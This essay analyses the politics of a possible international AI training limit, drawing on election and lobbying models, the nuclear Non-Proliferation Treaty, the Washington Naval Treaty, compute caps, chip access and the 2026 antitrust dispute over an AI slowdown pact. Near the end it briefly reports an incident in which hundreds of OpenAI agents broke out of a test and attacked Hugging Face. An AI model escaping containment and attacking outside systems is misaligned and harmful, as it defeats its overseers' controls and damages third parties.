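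In the model, a foreign government that faces no election offers the home government a concession in return for joining a project. The home country then votes, and an unforeseen event, such as a recession, makes the project more or less attractive there. Either government can propose new terms, but the old concession stands unless both agree to change it. The home government can therefore improve its terms only when it would rather quit than continue under the old ones. A party hostile to the project would quit in more situations, so it can get better terms more often. It will also sometimes quit when voters would have preferred to stay.

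Buisseret and Bernhardt derive a rule for how voters choose between a party friendly to the project and one hostile to it. Voters prefer the hostile party if they value the project at less than a threshold, which is the average value the two home parties put on the project before any concession, plus whatever part of the foreign government's gain it has not yet conceded. Suppose the friendly party values an AI limit at −1, the hostile party at −3 and the foreign government at 5. If the foreign government conceded 2 in the first deal, the threshold is −2 + 3 = 1, and a median voter who values the limit at 0 prefers the hostile party because it will negotiate harder. If it conceded 4, the threshold is −1 and the same voter prefers the friendly party, because there is little left to extract and the existing deal is worth protecting.

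A generous first deal thus helps a friendly incumbent stay in power, which the foreign government also wants. If an election is close enough, the two may sign an agreement whose immediate costs exceed its benefits, and the foreign government may offer more than the incumbent needed. A good deal hurts a hostile incumbent's chances of reelection, because voters no longer need a tough negotiator to get one. Close to an election, a hostile incumbent may refuse terms that would benefit both countries. When it does sign, it gets a larger concession than a friendly government would. If the deal cannot affect the election, the governments sign whenever the project is worthwhile for the two of them, however close the vote is.

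There is some evidence that the timing of elections affects the terms of agreements. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite a study which found that the International Monetary Fund demanded milder labour-market reforms when it negotiated a loan within six months of an election. That fits their model, although a lender might also ask less of a government because it fears unrest.

An AI treaty signed shortly before an American election could contain similar favours. China might grant the United States a looser inspection regime to help a president it preferred to deal with, and the next administration would start from those terms. Such concessions can last. The terms of the rebate on European budget contributions that Margaret Thatcher won for Britain in 1984 stayed in place until 2005.

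### Where lobbies enter

The parties' costs in these models need not reflect only their own convictions. In Harstad's survey, interest groups offer politicians money or other favours that depend on the policy they choose. A country's contribution to a shared good, such as lower emissions, is then

*a*(1 + *w*)/(1 + *l*) − *k*,

where *a* is the benefit of each extra unit, *k* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* and *l* are the shares of the winners and losers who have organised. With *a* = 10 and *k* = 2, the country contributes 8 if neither side organises. It also contributes 8 if both sides organise completely, because their efforts cancel out. If all the losers organise and none of the winners do, it contributes 3.

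The groups that lose from a treaty usually organise more easily than those that benefit. Much of the cost of an AI limit would fall on a few large companies, while the benefits of a safer world would be spread over everyone. The companies could press for weak terms during the negotiations and then press the government to break them. In the earlier example, if lobbying after the signature raised the permissive party's cost of complying from 6 to 9, a penalty of 8 would no longer make it comply, even though the treaty's text had not changed. Other countries might foresee this and settle for smaller promises that could withstand the lobbying.

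A government may also sign a treaty to protect itself from lobbies. An organised industry has little reason to invest in cheaper compliance if the government will respond by tightening the limit. If a treaty fixes the limit in advance, the industry gains by adapting, and the treaty can relieve the government of pressure to loosen the limit. Harstad shows that this benefit can lead more countries to join. But the result changes if companies can also lobby over whether to join, as AI developers surely would.

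### Do the assumptions hold for an AI limit?

A search found no studies that test either model on AI agreements, and there is no binding limit on AI to test them on. Still, some of the models' assumptions are easier to defend than others.

Elections favour the weak treaty only if voters notice the issue. If each unit of savings moved the incumbent's chances by one percentage point instead of ten, the weak treaty in the first example would be worth about 9.4 to the two governments and the strong one 13, so they would sign the strong one. AI is now visible enough to affect elections. Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of American voters in the November midterms, though not the most crucial issue. But those voters were thinking about construction near their homes. The Cato Institute's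 *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) observed that measures on data centres were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polls in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity and, in 2023, about 60% supported a six-month pause in development. Neither figure measures how many people would change their vote over a treaty. A treaty could also sway votes only if the parties differed on it. Most Republicans as well as most Democrats might favour a limit, much as most Republicans told CBS News that they did not want a data centre nearby. If both parties followed their voters, a weak treaty would give people no reason to choose one party over the other.

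Some politicians may think that an AI limit would benefit their own country even if no other country accepted one. Battaglini and Harstad rule this out by assuming that complying leaves everyone at home somewhat worse off. Without that assumption, even a treaty with no penalty could distinguish the parties, because the cautious one would keep it by choice and the permissive one would not. That would make symbolic agreements more attractive for AI than their model implies.

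Violations also have to be detectable. If a secret training run had only a 50% chance of discovery, a penalty of 8 would deter no better than a penalty of 4 that was sure to be imposed, and the treaty would be weaker than it looked. In Harstad's version of the model, the incumbent can adjust the chance of detection instead of the penalty. A government could therefore weaken an AI treaty by negotiating inspections out of it, which voters would probably find harder to notice than a missing sanction.

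Even when a government leaves a treaty openly, its reasons can be hard to judge. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance, and Russia later stopped observing it too, as Scher and colleagues recount. A permissive government that wanted to escape an AI limit could accuse China of cheating, whether or not it had good evidence. Voters who could not check the claim would not know whether their government was breaking the treaty or responding to a breach.

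China's lack of competitive elections is consistent with both models, which treat the foreign government as a single actor with no voters of its own. But it changes the kind of treaty each side would want. A ruler whose survival does not depend on the agreement has no electoral reason to weaken it, so in Battaglini and Harstad's model such a ruler signs a strong treaty or none. China might then accept penalties on itself that would bind any Chinese leader and, in return for compensation, agree to penalties on the United States that only one American party would respect. China would also have reason to doubt any promise that depended on an American election, so it might ask for compensation or stay prepared to start larger training runs.

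## Could leading AI states use a treaty to keep their lead?

An AI treaty could benefit the United States and China at everyone else's expense even if both complied with it. Critics of arms control have long compared it to a cartel, in which firms compete less with one another and keep newcomers out. In these critics' view, the strongest states use arms control to limit their own rivalry and stop others from acquiring weapons they already have.

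### The nuclear club

The usual example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia as heir to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964. Every other party must renounce nuclear weapons. India, which first tested a device in 1974, would have to disarm to join today.

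Some scholars see the NPT as a grand bargain, in which most states willingly gave up nuclear weapons to avoid living among dozens of nuclear powers. Others see it as a cartel that the superpowers forced on the rest. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two views using game theory. In its model, the superpowers have to coerce a few determined states, but they can do so only if most others comply voluntarily.

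Suppose, for illustration, that each superpower would spend up to 15 units of resources to prevent new nuclear states, and that coercing each holdout takes 4 units. Five holdouts would take 20 units, more than either superpower would spend alone. If they split this equally, each spends 10 and comes out 5 ahead. With twenty holdouts, each superpower's share is 40, far more than the 15 it would spend, so enforcement collapses.

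The superpowers also had to act together because neither wanted to discipline its own allies while its rival's allies armed themselves. Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of scholars' responses to this and related work, describes the collusion as a way both to prevent exploitation and to share the burden. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the superpowers' bad experiences with allies that had recently acquired nuclear weapons. France became a difficult partner in NATO, and China quarrelled with Moscow.

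The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a contributor to the forum, was not convinced. He thought the superpowers reached an agreement because the Soviet Union had caught up and each could now devastate the other. He also thought Moscow worried much more about West Germany than about China. If Nuti is right, Washington and Beijing might collude over AI only once each felt vulnerable to the other's systems, regardless of how their allies behaved.

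Coe and Vaynman found support for their model in records of the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted. More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons and only nine have them now, though some of the others would probably have given up without pressure.

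The superpowers opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to protect their own position as well as the peace. An American planning document from 1992, quoted in American Affairs, warned that unchecked proliferation might tempt Germany and Japan, both American allies, to acquire nuclear weapons and set them on a path to global competition. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) describes seven decades in which Washington pressed friends as well as enemies not to acquire nuclear weapons and, where that failed, tried to keep the new arsenals small or hidden. The paper argues that this policy is becoming less effective. Washington also applied it unevenly. It opposed Pakistan's programme, but Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said it would set its objections aside for the time being.

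None of this makes the NPT a captured treaty, because the superpowers' self-interest helped achieve its stated purpose of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The stronger complaint is about what the other parties were supposed to get in return.

### What the others were promised

The states that gave up nuclear weapons were promised credible movement towards disarmament and help with peaceful nuclear technology, according to the summary in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015). The disarmament clause is weak because it only obliges the parties to pursue negotiations in good faith, with no deadline or target for warhead numbers.

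The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow retired Cold War weapons, but none of the five has disarmed. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026), a Quincy Institute brief, warned of a three-way arms race because Russia and China have both modernised and expanded their nuclear programmes. It urged the Trump administration to accept Russia's offer of a one-year extension to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals. Russia had already stopped allowing inspections under the treaty.

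The nuclear powers did better on the second promise, to share peaceful nuclear technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists support for peaceful nuclear energy among the benefits that draw states into the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. But India obtained civil nuclear trade with the United States and other suppliers in 2008 without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the benefit was not reserved for states that had accepted the treaty's limits.

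The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear states gave up much of their bargaining power, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers kept their weapons. States without frontier AI would have the same reason to resist a permanent AI treaty.

### Why would a weaker state join?

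A state can sign a treaty freely and still end up worse off than before anyone proposed it. In *Ruling the World*, Lloyd Gruber attributes this to some states' "go-it-alone power". These states would benefit from an arrangement even if the others stayed out, and by going ahead they end the status quo the others preferred.

Suppose a weaker state gets 10 without an agreement. If its stronger neighbours sign one, it gets 4 by staying out and 6 by joining. It joins because 6 is better than 4, even though it was better off by 4 before the agreement existed. Its signature therefore shows only that staying out would have been worse.

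Gruber applied the argument to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Area (NAFTA). Once the United States and Canada had their own trade agreement, Mexico no longer had the option of a North America without one. This may explain why Mexico joined NAFTA, though it may also have wanted to protect its market reforms. In a later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2009), Gruber argued that the founders of Europe's monetary regime had extra power because they could deny other states the option of keeping the status quo.

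Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis* credits Gruber with a new insight into why states join such bodies, but disagrees with his account of why states do less balancing (combining against a stronger power). Go-it-alone power depends on limited balancing, because a weaker state with an alternative need not accept 6.

### Japan and the naval ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 formalized the ranking of the naval powers by limiting each one's tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Britain and the United States could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000 (a ratio of 5:5:3), and France and Italy 175,000 each.

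Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American figure and got 60%. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew Japan would settle for less. In return, Britain and the United States agreed not to further fortify most of their possessions in the western Pacific. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, judged that Japan could not win a building race against the much larger American economy. The 60% may have been better than anything Japan would have achieved without a treaty.

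Many Japanese officers still saw the ratio as a humiliation. The navies moved their competition to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships and raised Japan's share of some classes. That autumn a nationalist shot Japan's prime minister, who had pushed the treaty through. In 1934 Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same ceiling for every major navy. Britain and the United States refused, and Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936.

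The naval ratio contributed to Japan's turn to militarism by giving opponents of cooperation a simple grievance. The army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 also contributed, as did the Depression, which discredited the politicians who favoured cooperation. The ratio lasted only while Japan's leaders believed that an arms race would be worse.

### A cap just above the largest training run

A single compute threshold for all states resembles the common upper limit that Japan asked for. It can still favour the leading state, depending on how high the threshold is and whether other states can obtain chips.

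Suppose the leader's largest training run so far used 100 units of computation and a follower's used 20. Both are tripling the size of their runs every year. Better methods also cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the trend Scher and colleagues cite. The follower's methods are a year behind, so a unit of its computation achieves a third as much as a unit of the leader's. A treaty now caps all runs at 110 units.

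| | Leader's largest run | Follower's largest run | Leader's advantage, counting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 20 | 15-fold |
| After two years, no cap | 900 | 180 | 15-fold |
| After one year, capped | 110 | 60 | 5.5-fold |
| After two years, capped | 110 | 110 | 3-fold |

The cap stops the leader almost at once but lets the follower keep growing, so the follower catches up in computation within two years. The follower can't then pass the leader by training on more chips, though it can still do so by finding better methods. If the leader's methods leaked, or its researchers published them, the remaining threefold advantage would disappear too. A poorer country starting at 1 unit would need more than four years of tripling to reach the cap, if it could afford the chips.

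The cap would let the follower catch up only if it could buy chips. If export controls held the follower at 20 units, the leader would be 16.5 times ahead after two years, slightly more than today.

A cap far below the frontier can help the leader keep its lead if existing models are exempt. Suppose the limit is 1 unit and the leader may keep selling a model it trained with 100. Nobody else may train an equally capable model until methods become 100 times as efficient, which would take a little over four years on the same trend. A ban on research into better methods, such as the one in the MIRI draft, could make that wait much longer.

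A limit on training would leave the leading state some advantages wherever the limit was set. A state with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many copies of a permitted model. It might use them in its laboratories or armed forces, where the number of copies could matter as much as the ability of each.

### Who may own the chips

The MIRI draft's restrictions on chips for non-parties would give the leading powers the kind of leverage Gruber described. A country that can buy chips now would lose access once the main suppliers signed the treaty, and might join to regain it even if it thought the terms unfair.

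Leading states can already withhold access to AI models without a treaty. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models. A country that depends on remotely hosted models has little protection against such a decision. The suspension supports the fear that a treaty would leave other countries dependent on the states that hold the technology. But it also weakens the case against a treaty, because those countries are already dependent. A treaty could at least state the grounds on which a supplier may cut off a customer.

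Denying technology to rivals also has limits, because a cartel that excludes a capable country gives it a reason to build its own supply. American restrictions on China began with the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019 and widened to advanced chips in 2022. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, by its own account, was effectively shut out of China's market for data-centre computing by the end of its 2026 financial year. Nvidia said this had helped competitors attract more customers and developers, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. In July Huawei showed a system in Shanghai that links many of its own chips to train large models.

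The argument for denying chips to non-parties is that unsupervised chips anywhere could defeat the limit. This is reasonable if any country that accepts the limit can buy chips on the same terms as everyone else. The NPT offers no such route, since no state can now become a lawful nuclear power by complying with it. An AI treaty that let every compliant party buy chips freely would look more like a safety condition than a cartel. But if the leading states also had to approve each buyer, they could choose their competitors.

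Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that such exclusion would work only if the powers cooperated. If the United States refused to sell chips to a country and China supplied them instead, the country would still get its chips, and the United States would lose a customer and perhaps an ally. China's chips may not yet be good or plentiful enough to replace American ones everywhere, but each new generation will make a US refusal less effective on its own.

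### The fear of hobbling the leader

Many Americans worry about the reverse, that weaker states would use a treaty to hold the leader back. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that the United States clearly leads in AI, that its security depends in large part on this lead, and that many countries are working together to counter it. They expect that if the United States accepted new limits, other nations would use the time to catch up or move ahead.

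They doubt that governments without democratic and liberal values would join such an agreement, and think nations cheat on their commitments when their security or prosperity is threatened. In their view, checking compliance would probably require access to models, data and proprietary code that no competitor will give. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and bulky equipment, whereas the cost of training a capable AI system is falling. They also think international forums help authoritarian states weaken liberal norms, and cite cooperation between Russia and China on rules for the internet.

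The figures above support part of this argument. Even if everyone obeyed it, an equal cap with open chip sales would cut the leader's advantage from fifteenfold to threefold. That would weaken American primacy, but it does not show that the treaty would make no one safer. A leader that feared losing control of its own systems might accept a smaller lead in exchange for a slower race.

The Soviet Union helped to write and enforce the NPT because it wanted fewer nuclear states, so McBride and Thierer's claim that safety agreements will never bind illiberal nations is too broad. But the same government secretly developed biological weapons in breach of a convention that, as Wasil and colleagues recount, had no formal inspections. China may also have less interest in a limit on AI training than the Soviet Union had in the NPT.

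Much of McBride and Thierer's criticism also concerns a different kind of agreement. Their main example is a convention of broad principles on AI, human rights and democracy, and they object that nobody can define "aligned" or "safe" AI across cultures. A compute threshold avoids most of that problem because inspectors would have to count chips and measure their use. That is difficult, but it does not require governments to share a political philosophy.

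China's government has so far criticised the idea of a slowdown, even when the heads of the leading American companies proposed it. If a treaty were an easy way to hold back the United States, China should be eager for one.

### Why China rejects a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development instead.

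An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, said Amodei's real aim was to hold back China through technological barriers and preserve American hegemony. The accusation has some basis. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out. A cap combined with those controls would increase the leader's advantage.

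But Amodei does not speak for the American government. President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that month that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax" and that the United States had to beat China. He suggested that critics might be playing into China's hands. So a Chinese state newspaper saw the slowdown as an American plot, while the American president saw it as possibly helping China. Either could be right about a particular treaty, because its terms would decide who gained.

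Chinese experts have given reasons other than rivalry for rejecting calls to slow AI development. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays a South China Morning Post report of a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that development mattered most and that no single worry should stop it. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He favoured mandatory incident reporting and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist.

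Gao's proposal would do less than a compute cap to keep the current leaders ahead, since a state that is behind could train a model of any size if the model stayed within the limits set for it. It is also much harder to enforce. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that a company may not know in advance when a model will cross those limits. Counting computation avoids that problem, which is the main argument for a cap despite its unequal effects.

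### A rival forum in Shanghai

China has also been building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders, and gives the aim as beneficial, safe and fair AI. The article mentions no limit on AI training.

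*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the organization's proposed design with 14 other international AI bodies and instruments. Each one's score was the weight it gives to sovereignty, development and openness minus the weight it gives to rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the European Union's AI Act −2. The paper concluded that no established multilateral body combined WAICO's development agenda with membership open to any sovereign state, whatever its political system.

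That finding depends partly on where one draws the line, because UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to all and scored +1. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua, in Beijing, and they wrote before the signing. At that time WAICO had almost no formal structure, and it scored 1 on a five-point scale for features such as a budget, a secretariat and voting rules.

The choice of forum affects who can use a treaty to stay ahead. In a two-member council, Washington and Beijing could agree on terms that other states could only accept or refuse. A body with a broad membership gives smaller states more chances to demand something in return, and a rival body gives them an alternative, which reduces the leaders' power to go it alone. But WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, does not control the supply of American chips, and the United States is unlikely to let it decide how American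 companies train models. A host country that supplies technology and training to the other members could also turn the forum to its own advantage.

### What would the other states get?

At WAICO's launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also quotes Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praising China's leadership and predicting that WAICO could become a leading organisation. Speeches at a Chinese ceremony, reported by Chinese state media, are weak evidence of what governments would accept in a negotiation. The documents that Guey and colleagues scored are better evidence. The African Union's AI strategy scored +1.5, with heavy emphasis on closing the gap between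 rich and poor countries, while the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide scored 0.

Many states without frontier AI may therefore care less about how strict a cap is than about access to the AI it permits. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications, as the IAEA shares peaceful nuclear technology. By Coe and Vaynman's logic, sharing would serve the leading states' own interests, since they would have fewer countries to coerce if more complied willingly. But they would have no reason to share more than was needed to secure compliance, and the NPT shows that this can be little once the other parties have lost their leverage.

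The form of the benefit offered to other states also matters. China has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, which may be useful but do not threaten its lead. Remote access to a model is more valuable, but the supplier can switch it off. A recipient with its own copy of the model could keep using it after a dispute with the supplier, but anyone who held the copy could retrain it or remove its safeguards, which the treaty might be meant to prevent. A monitored data centre in the recipient's country is a possible compromise. The host would keep the chips if the supplier lost interest, and inspectors could still see how much computation the centre used.

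## Could AI companies use a treaty to shut out rivals?

States would hold the votes in an AI treaty, but companies would own most of the data centres under inspection, and those companies have competitors. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. A firm that cuts its prices to ruin a competitor loses money straight away and may never get it back. Raising a competitor's costs helps the firm at once, even if the competitor survives, because the competitor then has to charge more or sell less.

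### Why would a company want regulation?

Suppose a treaty requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $50 million a year on security, audits and legal advice. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue for two imaginary firms, along with two other ways of charging for the same rule.

| Rule | Firm earning $50 billion | Firm earning $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer pays $50 million | 0.1% | 50% |
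| Every developer pays 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Only developers above a size threshold pay $50 million | 0.1% | Nothing |

The first rule would probably put the small firm out of business. The third looks harmless to it, but if the firm grows past the threshold, it takes on the whole $50 million cost at once. If its revenue were $500 million by then, that cost would take 10% of it, and the firm might prefer to stay small.

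The large firm pays too, so it needs something in return. If it makes 25 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs $200 million of new sales to cover its costs. It would have to win every customer of two small firms to get that much, which hardly justifies the lobbying. But if weaker competition lets it charge 1% more without losing customers, it gains $500 million. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports that prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, after adjusting for quality. An established developer might want fewer newcomers mainly because they push prices down.

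R Street counts five or six companies that have taken turns at the technological frontier, with another ten close behind, and thinks this competition gives the leaders a motive for capture. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, instead thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate and others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, the leaders have less need for a barrier against rivals, but two companies could agree on one more easily than ten could.

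Companies seldom argue for such a rule by saying it would hurt their competitors. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how they can benefit from a moral argument that others make. For moral reasons, Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. A politician could help the bootleggers while using the Baptists' arguments to defend the laws.

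R Street casts advocates of AI safety as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that people in the industry may share their fears, but argues that the resulting rules burden small firms most. The theory explains how a rule wins support, not whether the rule is good. The Baptists might have been right about drink. Similarly, AI could be as dangerous as advocates believe, and a treaty could still contain a clause whose only effect is to protect incumbents.

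R Street would rather leave AI governance to private standards bodies, insurers and competing certifiers. It expects lax certifiers to lose credibility and then customers, and offers credit-rating agencies as an example. But private rules can also be captured, and with fewer people watching. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them.

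### What a treaty adds to a national rule

A strict national rule can hurt the companies that ask for it, because it doesn't bind their foreign competitors, and start-ups can avoid it by moving abroad. A treaty prevents both, so a company that would fight an American limit might accept an international one. The chemical company DuPont, for instance, came to support limits on ozone-destroying chemicals on the condition that they were international. Under the MIRI draft, a developer that moved to a country outside the treaty would also have trouble buying chips.

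A treaty is also harder to repeal than a domestic law, which makes a favourable clause more valuable to a company and worth more lobbying. A large firm that gains $500 million a year from higher prices and pays $50 million a year to comply is $450 million a year better off. If it discounts future profits at 10% a year, the rule is worth about $1.4 billion to it today if the next government repeals it after four years, and about $3.8 billion if it lasts for twenty.

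A treaty can also legalize a joint limit that companies could not agree on by themselves without legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a deal between AI companies to slow down could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

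A deal to limit training could be very profitable for AI companies. Suppose two leading developers each spend $20 billion a year on training, largely to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $10 billion, each saves $10 billion and loses perhaps $4 billion because its products improve more slowly, for a net gain of $6 billion. If only one cuts, it saves $10 billion but loses $15 billion of business, for a net loss of $5 billion, and its rival gains $11 billion. Neither will cut alone, and each would be tempted to cheat on a private deal. A treaty would solve this problem for them because inspectors would check that both comply. The savings and losses are the same whether the companies want to avoid a catastrophe or just to save money.

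If governments impose a limit, a company that keeps to it is obeying the law and doesn't need an agreement with other companies. Companies may also campaign together for such a limit. In 1961 the US Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by lobbying jointly for laws that would harm truckers, even though they intended that harm.

### Is AI safety unusually easy to capture?

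Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, this is because the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few large companies hold most of the power. Captured rules could shut out smaller developers and harm the public. Metcalf also criticises several proposals for preventing capture.

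Complexity matters most when a rule depends on what a model can do. Officials then need developers' expertise, and a developer can suggest definitions that shift the burden to others. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set the safety threshold for a class of models also influences when its competitors may release theirs. The problem is smaller for a compute threshold, because inspectors can count chips without a developer's advice. But somebody still has to choose the threshold, and developers know best what a given amount of computation will produce.

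High stakes could encourage capture by making influence over the rules worth more money, but they could also hinder it by attracting attention. Public support for AI regulation ranges from 62% to 79% in the surveys Longterm Wiki summarises, and journalists and rivals would be looking for any favour a company sought in a famous treaty. This attention offers less protection against favours in a technical annex, which few voters will read.

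A small number of companies can organise easily, as Stigler's followers would expect. But they do not always want the same thing, and the firms left outside can complain loudly, as they did in September 2026. Other industries are concentrated too. Two companies make most of the world's large airliners, and the American regulator let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. Showing that AI is *unusually* open to capture would require comparing it with aviation, drugs and banking, though Metcalf's case for caution holds up without that comparison.

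Capture could also weaken rules or prevent them, in addition to producing the strict, incumbent-protecting rules that worry Metcalf. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* mostly feared weak rules or none. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, list "regulation stifles innovation" among the most common industry narratives. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use their own safety techniques to fend off oversight. A developer could use "AI safety" to shape a treaty, or to prevent one by claiming to have the problem under control.

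### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

People debated these arguments publicly after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI systems were starting to help build their own successors. He also cited a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

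He proposed three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other developers did. Next, leading developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

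The second step was the legal problem because competitors would be discussing how fast to improve their products. Amodei wanted the American government to mediate these discussions "or at least enable" them, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but would not have to take part.

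Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day, but Musk had a different kind of slowdown in mind. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That might reduce misuse by outsiders. But the slowdown would fall on customers while the companies kept building stronger models and using them internally, where Amodei's fear of losing control would apply just as much.

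Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected on 13 September. He called the proposal the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape AI regulation, and wrote that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". The next day Altman said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. On 15 September his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that the three did not need a waiver to talk about it.

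Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said the same day that companies wanting both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. He called the combination "moat-digging", after the business term for an advantage that keeps competitors away. He said that he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic.

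Amodei and Lehane could both have been right about the law, because they were describing different activities. Lehane meant talks about safety, while Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes Amodei's waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. A legal analysis on Mondaq explains why that difference matters. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and by the same reasoning developers could reasonably exchange reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Release dates, training budgets and the speed of progress are much closer to what companies compete on. A company may decide by itself to slow down, but agreeing with rivals to do so is legally riskier.

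On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026) found in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint cites only press reports and executives' public statements, not internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as a sign of intent. If courts accepted the first point, a company's request for permission could be used as evidence against it.

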